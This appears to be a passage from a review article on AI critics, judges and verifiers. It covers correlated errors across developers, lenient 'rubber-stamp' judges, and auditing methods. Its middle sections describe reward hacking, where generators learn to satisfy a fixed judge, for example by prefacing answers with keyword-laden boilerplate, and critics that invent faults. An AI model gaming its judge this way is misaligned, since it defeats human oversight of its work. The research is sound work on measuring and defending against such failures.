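Gains were also larger for Sudoku and mathematics than for factual questions, because checking a solution to a puzzle is often much easier than finding one. Checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it, so a different model can help on factual questions only if it knows something the generator doesn't.

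However, some of the difference in verifier gain between self-review and review across families must come from the quality of the generators, not their relationship to the reviewer. When a large model reviews its own solutions, the mistakes may be subtle, and its accuracy leaves little room for improvement. Its average across families includes solutions by much smaller models, which make more mistakes and probably more obvious ones. The family labels are also loose. The four DeepSeek models are the retrained Qwen models mentioned above, so a Qwen2.5 model that reviews one of them counts as coming from another family. In a separate analysis of how training affects reviewing, the paper counts a base model and its finished version as two families. These problems don't overturn the finding on similarity, but they make the size of the benefit hard to estimate.

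### Mistakes that different developers' models share

Other studies have compared the mistakes that models make, and they give less reason to trust another developer's model as a reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used mostly multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

When two models on the HELM leaderboard both answer a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, according to Song (2026) in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Chance alone would give 33% if each question had three equally likely wrong answers. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although neither company has described any link between the two models. More accurate models agreed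 more in their errors, even when they came from different developers.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants a critic that is both strong and independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that the overlap between two models' mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, grew as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. This resembles self-preference, except that the favoured model can come from another company.

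Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them. If they had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about eight models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these seven. On the rest, a panel of reviewers from every company in the test would have approved the mistake almost unanimously.

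Hard questions account for some of this overlap. To separate them out, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimated each model's chance of failing a question from how many other models failed it. For a pair of models i and j, their index is the average over all questions of

a × (Y_i Y_j − p_i p_j).

Here Y is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't, p is its estimated chance of failing a question that hard, and a is the share of the other models that got the question right. The index is about zero if the two models fail independently on questions of the same difficulty. Joint failures on easy questions raise it most, because difficulty explains them least.

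Among 18 models from six families, the links were strong within families such as Llama, but some models from different developers were also linked. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro formed one such group, and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o formed another. Three of the models then judged answers to new questions. The more closely a judge was linked to the model it judged, the less reliable its approval tended to be, with a rank correlation of about 0.51. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any judge's approval is less reliable when the generator is less accurate, and the calculation doesn't remove that effect.

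Kuai and colleagues also tried using the index to combine the three judges' verdicts. A simple majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Also reducing the weight of closely linked judges raised it to 88.2%, only 0.1 points more.

Forecasting gives the highest correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This figure can't be used in the formula above, which is for answers that are either right or wrong. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

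### Three AI reviewers of the same paper

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reviews, whereas the studies so far compare their answers. The researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original referees' reports, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. All three are general-purpose models from different developers. The researchers split the reviews into single criticisms and compared each criticism in one review with each in another, counting two as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and the researchers corrected the totals for its error rate.

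Criticisms from two AI reviewers were similar in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 5.1% for an AI reviewer and a human, and 3.4% for two human referees.

The sixfold difference exaggerates the contrast, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each. Two short lists that share two points have a larger proportion of matching pairs than two long lists that also share two. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. On those averages, two AI reviews had about 3.7 matching pairs, or nearly one for each criticism in a review, and two human reviews had about 2.6, or one for every three or four criticisms. The difference in matches per criticism is closer to threefold, which is still large.

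It's less clear whether the overlap reflects shared blind spots. Reviewers who can list only five faults will probably choose the most important ones, and good reviewers should agree on those. All three models also worked from the same instructions, whereas journal editors often pick referees for their different expertise. Each model reviewed each paper only once, so it's unknown whether two reviews by GPT-5.2 would have overlapped more than one by GPT-5.2 and one by Claude.

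Together, the three developers' models commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the referees' criticisms, but made the same complaint in only 46.3% of cases, so they left out more than half of what human referees objected to. The models also raised points that no referee had. These made up 26% of the models' criticisms, and scientists in the field judged 81.8% of them to be correct.

### One outside review or two reviews by the same model?

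A second review can come from the same model or a different one. Song compared these options in October 2026. The paper distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work (context), has not reviewed the work before (temporal), is not subordinate to the generator (structural), or is a different model (model independence).

The test used 30 Korean texts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, again without training as critics. The table shows the results when the reviewer's instructions did not include the original request. F1 combines catch rate and flag precision into one score.

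| Reviewer | Catch rate | Flag precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (a cheaper model) | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4's F1 score was not significantly better than that of a fresh session of Claude. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. Gemini Flash did no better than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work in the conversation where it had written it, so coming from another developer didn't make up for being a weaker model.

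Pairing Claude with a different model caught more errors than using Claude twice. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

However, GPT-5.4 alone also caught more errors than Claude alone, so the pair may have done better because it included a better reviewer. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which was possible for 29 texts. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors in those texts and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

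The counts also allow a direct check on independence. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If they had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude missed. As in the worked example, the outside reviewer did worse on the errors Claude had missed, where a second reviewer matters most, though some errors were presumably hard for any reviewer.

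Which model reviewed better depended on the kind of text. On code, a fresh session of Claude had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. On tutorials, Claude had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 40.7%. Song suggests that a generator may understand its own way of programming better than an outsider does, but didn't test this. An automatic keyword search attributed 136 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to reviewers treating a feature or tool in the text as nonexistent, apparently because they hadn't learned about it.

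These numbers are less certain than they look, for several reasons. GPT-5.4 belongs to a newer generation of models than the two from Google. Claude and GPT-5.4 ran in different software, each with its own built-in instructions, while the Google models had no such instructions. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors that it later looked for. The program that matched comments to errors could credit a comment that identified the right line but not the fault. It may also have missed some of Claude's matches in the first round, because it compared keywords with descriptions in Korean and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English.

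Song also discloses that Claude's reviews survive only as transcriptions. Song excluded one set of 30 reviews because 92% of the comments appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the first round. Across all combinations of rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. In older data from another benchmark, mixed and same-model pairs differed by only 0.5 points, well within chance.

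### Does training matter more than lineage?

None of the reviewers in the last three comparisons had been trained as critics, so the comparisons can't show whether a separately trained critic would need to come from another developer. One earlier result suggests that it might not. Xie and colleagues trained a critic from its generator's own base model, and it raised the pass rate on programming problems slightly more than GPT-4o, which is a stronger model from another developer but had no such training.

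*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured how training affects critics of images. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, makes a picture from a request, such as one for a computer keyboard above a zebra. A critic that can read both text and images lists the picture's faults, and a third model edits the picture to correct them. The study changed only the critic and kept the pictures and the editor the same. The critic's training examples came from a program that detects objects and colours, so it can identify which part of a request a picture fails to meet.

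The critic, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, identified exactly the right corrections for 33.3% of the faulty pictures before training and 70.8% afterwards. The share of correct pictures for which it proposed changes fell from 22.0% to 6.5%. The skill carried over to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose pictures were not in the critic's training data.

The researchers trained Molmo, a critic from another model family, in the same way. The table shows the average share of pictures that met the request after editing. Before editing, the average was 42.2%.

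| Critic | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 59.4% |
| Molmo | 52.4% | 56.5% |

Training improved both critics by more than the gap between the two untrained critics. But neither critic is related to the image generator, so the experiment can't show how much a critic gains from being separate from the generator. The scores behind these gains came from the same detector that supplied the training examples. When a person checked samples of the repaired pictures, the trained Qwen critic's estimated advantage over the untrained one fell from 9.0 points to 3.4.

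Nath, Kumar and Lall (2026) varied the critic's relationship to the generator in *Prompt Codebooks*. Their system improves the instructions that a model receives before it answers. Llama-3.1-8B answers practice questions, and a critic explains how the instructions caused its errors so that the system can rewrite them. The critic's own instructions also improve during practice, which is "training" in a loose sense, since its weights never change. The scores are the answering model's averages over six benchmarks after practice, without the critic.

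| Critic during practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with improving instructions | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with improving instructions | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with fixed instructions | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (a smaller model) | 39.9 |

The best critic was the same Llama model as the generator. Improving its instructions raised the score by 4.4 points, while switching to Qwen, another developer's model, lowered it by 2.9. Qwen isn't weaker in general, since without any of this practice it scored 45.2 on the same benchmarks and Llama scored 35.5. Perhaps a Llama critic is better at guessing which instructions a Llama model will follow, much as critics trained for a particular generator helped it more than critics trained for another.

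The result provides little evidence about blind spots, however, because the critic could see the correct answer to every practice question. A gap in knowledge that both models share does no harm when the critic has the answer. The critic only had to explain the failure, and resembling the model that failed may help with that. The similarity that Lu and colleagues measured could still hurt a critic that has to find the fault without an answer key.

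Separating the two effects would require training two critics of similar ability on the same examples, one from the generator's own base model and one from another developer's. Both would then review that generator's natural mistakes without seeing the answers. None of these studies made that comparison.

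## When does a critic approve almost everything, and how can that be detected?

A rubber stamp is a critic with a very high over-acceptance rate. It passes most faulty outputs along with the sound ones, so its approval carries little information. Overall accuracy can hide this. If 90% of a generator's outputs are sound, a critic that passes everything is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. A critic that catches half of the faults and wrongly rejects 6% of the sound outputs is far more useful, yet its accuracy is slightly lower, at 89.6%.

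Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that many model judges approve almost everything. They gave 14 general-purpose models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had each model write feedback for the students. All 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid, and experts did the same for the comments from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments, but also typically approved more than 75% of the invalid ones.

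Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with those two rates would be right 90.7% of the time, less often than one that approved everything. Of the comments it approved, 94.0% would be valid, only slightly more than the 92.5% of all comments that were valid. Self-preference can't explain much of this leniency, because the judge wrote at most one of the six sets of comments.

Adding judges helped little. A majority vote of all 14 approved 80.8% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges rejected it lowered this to 69.1%, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were approved by all 14 judges. The strictest single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, approved 46.5% of the invalid comments but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones.

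Some judges err almost entirely in the generator's favour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested several models on judging whether medical answers met the criteria in a rubric, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed with the majority on 38.1% of its judgments. On about 37% it credited an answer with something the majority found missing, and on only about 1% did it do the reverse. It may have been lenient partly because the answers came from another Qwen model, or it may simply have been a weak judge.

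### Similar scores, opposite errors

Newer judges can approve too much or reject too much, and a summary score may not show which. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers, which check an AI agent's work against a rubric. Investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria from 24 banking tasks, such as whether a figure in a spreadsheet was correct. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate. The study therefore used the F1 score for unmet criteria, which is zero for such a verifier.

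But F1 still combines the two kinds of error, so the table gives each error rate separately, calculated from the paper's counts, for the banking tasks and for a set of personal tasks such as managing a calendar.

| Tasks and verifier | F1 | Over-acceptance | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Banking: Gandalf, running on GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
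| Personal: Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Personal: Archipelago | 0.842 | 2.5% | 50.2% |

Gandalf, which the researchers built, opens the agent's files and runs its own checks. Two versions of Gandalf, each using a different model, showed no statistically clear difference in F1. But one passed about one in seven unmet criteria, while the other passed one in 37 and rejected more than twice as many met criteria. Archipelago judges from a text snapshot of the agent's files, which may not show whether the agent sent a message or booked an event. On the personal tasks, it wrongly rejected half of the met criteria.

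### Why critics become lenient

A critic that trains mostly on sound outputs can learn that approval usually pays. Suppose it earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 90% of its training examples are sound. By passing everything, it earns 0.9 on average. If it catches a share d of the faults and rejects a share r of the sound outputs, it earns

0.9(1 − r) + 0.1d,

which is higher than 0.9 only if d is more than nine times r. A critic that can catch half of the faults must therefore keep its over-rejection rate below 5.6% before looking for faults pays at all.

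There is little direct evidence for this cause. Kong and colleagues' proof verifier passed fewer invalid proofs after extra training on mostly faulty ones, which fits the explanation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. The model caught only 1.7% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, the field its training reviews came from. Imitating reviews may teach a model what a review looks like without teaching it to check a calculation. However, the model was much smaller than the best reviewers in the test, so its training data may not be the cause.

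A critic may also approve almost everything because it defers to what the generator has already said. The self-attribution bias described in the section on self-review is one form of this, but the generator's reasoning can also sway a separate reviewer. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint, for example that most people had chosen a certain option or that the user believed it was right. A model from another developer then read the question, the hint, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

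| Reviewer | Majority hint, alone | Majority hint, after reading Qwen | User's opinion, alone | User's opinion, after reading Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 71.5% |

Qwen alone scored 83.0% with the majority hint and 65.5% with the user's opinion, so a reviewer that always deferred to Qwen would have had the same scores. Kimi-K2.5 came close to the second score when the hint was the user's opinion. But with the majority hint, it scored far below what either model scored alone. Deference can't explain that drop, because Kimi-K2.5 must have changed many of Qwen's right answers to wrong ones. Qwen's reasoning may have drawn more attention to the hint, though the paper doesn't test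 this.

Each score rests on 200 questions and has no confidence interval, but differences of 30 or 40 points are too large to be chance. A critic's score when working alone therefore doesn't predict how it will judge after reading someone else's reasoning. A developer can test for this effect by giving the critic the same outputs with and without the reasoning.

Vague criteria are easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion and all three stronger models disagreed. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons:

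- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. For example, it might pass an answer that names a drug but omits the maximum dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or left it out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the precise claim.

The weaker of two judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help with the first group, since the judge then has to give a verdict on each part.

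A judge with vague criteria can still write an impressive critique. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found that judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on the same surface features. Three judges ranked 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99) but agreed much less about individual outputs (0.72). Sharing only the rubric structure restored 62% of the judges' total agreement. Agreement between critics is therefore weak evidence that any of them has checked the content.

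Length can also make a critique look more careful than it is. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude reviews of scientific papers, but not the papers themselves, and had it rate the reasoning in the reviews. Reviews by an AI system averaged 3.50 out of 5 and reviews by people averaged 2.86, but length and venue explained 74% of the difference.

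### A generator that learns what the critic will pass

A critic can become a rubber stamp without changing at all. If a generator trains for long enough against a fixed critic, it may learn to satisfy the critic without doing better work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

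A judge's score combines an answer's true quality with bias, which is whatever else the judge rewards, such as length or self-praise. Training raises the total score, but the increase can come from bias alone while true quality stays flat or falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised outputs against a reward model. Its score kept rising, but a separate "gold" score, which stood for true quality, rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

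Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with a model judge and a rubric (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, also scored answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

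Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that always scores too high by the same amount can't make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's errors might change as the generator's style changes, but the researchers also saw the answers converge on similar templates, which supports their interpretation.

To track how reliable the judge's approvals were, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected at regular points in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges came from OpenAI and the generator from Alibaba, so using a critic from another developer was not enough by itself to keep approvals reliable.

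Even an accurate judge can mislead if the rubric leaves something out. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain and 8.6% for things it should avoid or get right. When the three reference models used the rubric, they chose the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

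A generator can exploit a judge even if the generator's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a generator's instructions to raise its score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser had the generator begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The score rose, although the passage added nothing of substance.

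Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always works. On the science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. It slowed the decline, but the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the generator write answers given the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. A rising probability suggests that the generator is learning to follow the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this probability peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. GPT-4o-mini's own score rose almost to the end, so that score alone would not have shown when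 to stop training.

### The critic that must always find something

An obvious response to a lenient critic is to tell it to be harsher, but this often exchanges one error for the other. Suppose a critic forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. The impressions follow two overlapping bell curves, and the average for faulty outputs is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for sound ones. A demand for harshness lowers the level of suspicion at which the critic objects. It doesn't move the curves apart. With 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, the results would be:

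| Critic | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Rejections that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | – | 90.0% |
| Lenient | 30 | 19 | 61% | 91.1% |
| Strict | 60 | 96 | 38% | 86.4% |
| Very harsh | 90 | 372 | 19% | 61.8% |

A critic that writes comments must also give a reason for each rejection. If it finds no fault but its instructions require one, it may invent one, as GPT-3.5 did when asked to find problems with a correct answer. The versions of CriticGPT that caught more real bugs also invented bugs more often.

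Dücker and colleagues saw a small version of this trade-off when they gave Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions and on how to inspect the files. Gandalf then judged criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. Its catch rate rose by 2.4 points and its flag precision fell by 3.0 points, leaving F1 about the same.

A rubric can also cause a judge to mark faults that aren't there. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that rubrics written by a model often included requirements the user had never stated, which the paper calls "phantom criteria". Under such a rubric, an agent that did everything the user asked would still lose points, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

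Giving a critic better evidence can reduce both errors, because it moves the two curves apart. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on papers with planted errors. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics papers. Given long instructions that set out what to check, it caught 61.0%, and a smaller share of its flags were false. The long instructions led it to write and run 21 multi-line Python scripts on those papers, compared with none under the short ones.

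### How to audit a critic

Auditing a critic requires outputs whose faults are known. Auditors can plant errors in copies of some human-checked outputs and mix the altered copies with clean ones. The share of altered copies that the critic approves is its over-acceptance rate, and the share of clean copies that it rejects is its over-rejection rate. The clean copies are essential because a critic that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the altered ones.

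*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested reviewing models on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all recent and posted after the models' training data ended. Language models planted four types of error: wrong mathematics, wrong numbers, misreported citations and general problems such as contradictions. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Every paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, usually with four errors each, making 357 errors in total. Three models from different developers then judged whether each review had identified each error.

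The table shows catch rates for some of the twelve systems, with 95% confidence intervals. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from several developers with code, algebra software and retrieval of the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% ± 6.2 | 76.7% ± 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% ± 6.6 | 81.1% ± 5.3 |
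| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% ± 9.1 | 72.2% ± 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% ± 5.7 | 51.1% ± 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instructions | 11.9% ± 5.8 | 11.1% ± 5.8 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 1.7% ± 1.7 |

Breaking the results down by severity and type makes them much more informative. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, while the two small open reviewers in the test missed over 95% of the blatant ones. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 79.5% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the citation errors. It was therefore close to a rubber stamp for citations, despite an overall catch rate of 61.3%.

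The benchmark counts false flags rather than rejected papers, so anyone using one of these reviewers to screen papers would still need to know how many clean ones it would reject. A person checked the matching of reviews to errors for only one paper. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, as experiments in an earlier section showed.

Small audits give very uncertain results. If a critic catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%, but if it catches 12 of 15, the interval runs from 55% to 93%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers adjusted until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9%. The 80% figure was unreliable both because the sample was small and because the judge had been tuned on it, so an audit should also use cases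 that played no part in the critic's development.

A test of the critic should also use the current generator's outputs. A critic that did well on earlier outputs may do badly once the generator has learned what the critic will approve. Tests on a fixed set of outputs can even favour the wrong critic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that judges that reason before scoring do better on such tests, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when the judges supply rewards for training.

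Known error rates can correct a lenient critic's estimate of how good a generator is. If the critic passes a share c of sound outputs and a share f of faulty ones, then

share of sound outputs = (approval rate − f) / (c − f).

Suppose c is 96% and f is 75%, as for the typical judge in Jain and colleagues' experiment. If the judge approves 92% of a new generator's comments, the estimated share of valid comments is about 81%. If it approves 93%, the estimate rises to 86%. The closer c and f are, the more a small change in the approval rate changes the estimate. If c and f are equal, the formula gives no estimate.

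Jain and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by combining all 14 judges. With experts' verdicts on five generators, they could estimate the share of a sixth generator's comments that were valid to within 1.2 percentage points. But their method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which would not hold for a generator trained against the judge.

People should also check a sample of approvals, since tests with planted errors can't show which natural faults get through. Suppose a critic approves 900 of 1,000 outputs. People check 100 of the approved outputs and find 8 faulty, which suggests 72 among all 900. They also check 50 of the 100 rejected outputs and find 14 faulty, which suggests 28 among all 100. Although about 92% of the approved outputs are sound, the critic has approved about 72 of an estimated 100 faulty outputs. People couldn't estimate that share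 without sampling the rejections. Even if they find no faults in 100 approvals, up to about 3% of all approvals could still be faulty.

The checkers will sometimes disagree. The two bankers who independently judged Dücker and colleagues' criteria gave the same verdict on 92.1% of them, so a critic that disagrees with one person on 8% of cases may be doing as well as another person would. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping cases by how much people agree about them and then, within each group, comparing the critic with a person whose verdicts were held out.

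### One verifier through 32 redesigns

Rosset and colleagues checked their Universal Verifier, which decides whether an agent has completed a web task, after every round of changes. They compared its verdicts with human labels that marked 140 of an agent's attempts as successes or failures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A verifier that passes everything has a kappa of 0, however high its accuracy. The first author made 32 rounds of changes over three weeks, and the Universal Verifier's kappa rose from near 0 to about 0.7.

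Better rubrics accounted for about half of the rise. Besides removing phantom criteria, the researchers had the model write the rubric before it saw the agent's attempt, because otherwise it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They also matched each criterion with the most relevant screenshots and gave those screenshots priority over the agent's claims of success.

The next table compares the result with those of two older verifiers, each tested with its original model and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. The second test used 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators.

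| Verifier and model | First test: over-acceptance | First test: over-rejection | Second test: over-acceptance | Second test: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

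In the first test, the newer model mostly made the older verifiers stricter, so they passed fewer failures but rejected many more successes. The Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either older verifier with the same model, which suggests that the redesign helped. It still rejected nearly a third of the successes.

The second test is fairer, because the first used the same 140 attempts that had guided the redesign. The published rates imply only about 60 failures in the first test, so an over-acceptance rate of 1% is less than one attempt. The second test had fewer than 20 successes, which makes the 31% very uncertain.

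Rosset and colleagues then had Claude Code try to improve the verifier on its own. It had to raise kappa without raising over-acceptance, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. Starting without the expert's prompts, Claude Code reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. It also improved on the expert's best version when given that as a starting point.

The outside annotators labelled each attempt before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. They changed 16.6% of their judgments about success, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier's output showed something they had missed. People who check a critic's approvals can therefore be too lenient as well. Some annotators may instead have deferred to a persuasive explanation, and the published changes don't distinguish between the two. Recording annotators' verdicts before showing them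 the critic's at least lets researchers count how many change.

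## How does a critic score factual accuracy?

A critic usually checks a report claim by claim, because a single verdict on the whole text can hide a serious error among mostly true claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach using biographies written by language models, and most later methods follow the same steps.

The four-sentence biography of Dorothy Hodgkin, which wrongly dates her Nobel Prize to 1969, shows how this works. The critic first splits the sentences into claims that each contain one piece of information:

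1. Hodgkin was born in Cairo.
2. She was born in 1910.
3. She read chemistry.
4. She studied at Somerville College, Oxford.
5. She used X-ray crystallography to work out the structure of penicillin.
6. She used it to work out the structure of vitamin B12.
7. She received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
8. She received it in 1969.

Each claim must then make sense on its own, so claim 8 becomes "Dorothy Hodgkin received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1969". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims this way in answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The model replaced pronouns and incomplete names, and added missing dates, causes, comparisons and any background needed to understand the claim.

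Next, the critic retrieves evidence, for example from Wikipedia or a web search, and judges each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. An article that gives the year as 1964 contradicts claim 8, and if it doesn't mention what Hodgkin studied, claim 3 is undecided. Undecided claims are common. When people checked the 1,913 claims in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, they found 48.6% supported, 13.1% contradicted and 29.2% undecided. The rest were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

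FActScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "not supported", so the label doesn't always mean false. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. For seven others, the annotators had to read a whole page, often finding that it left out something it should have included if the claim were true. Three labels were mistakes. One of these was for the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's Wikipedia article confirms this, but Arbore's own article doesn't mention it.

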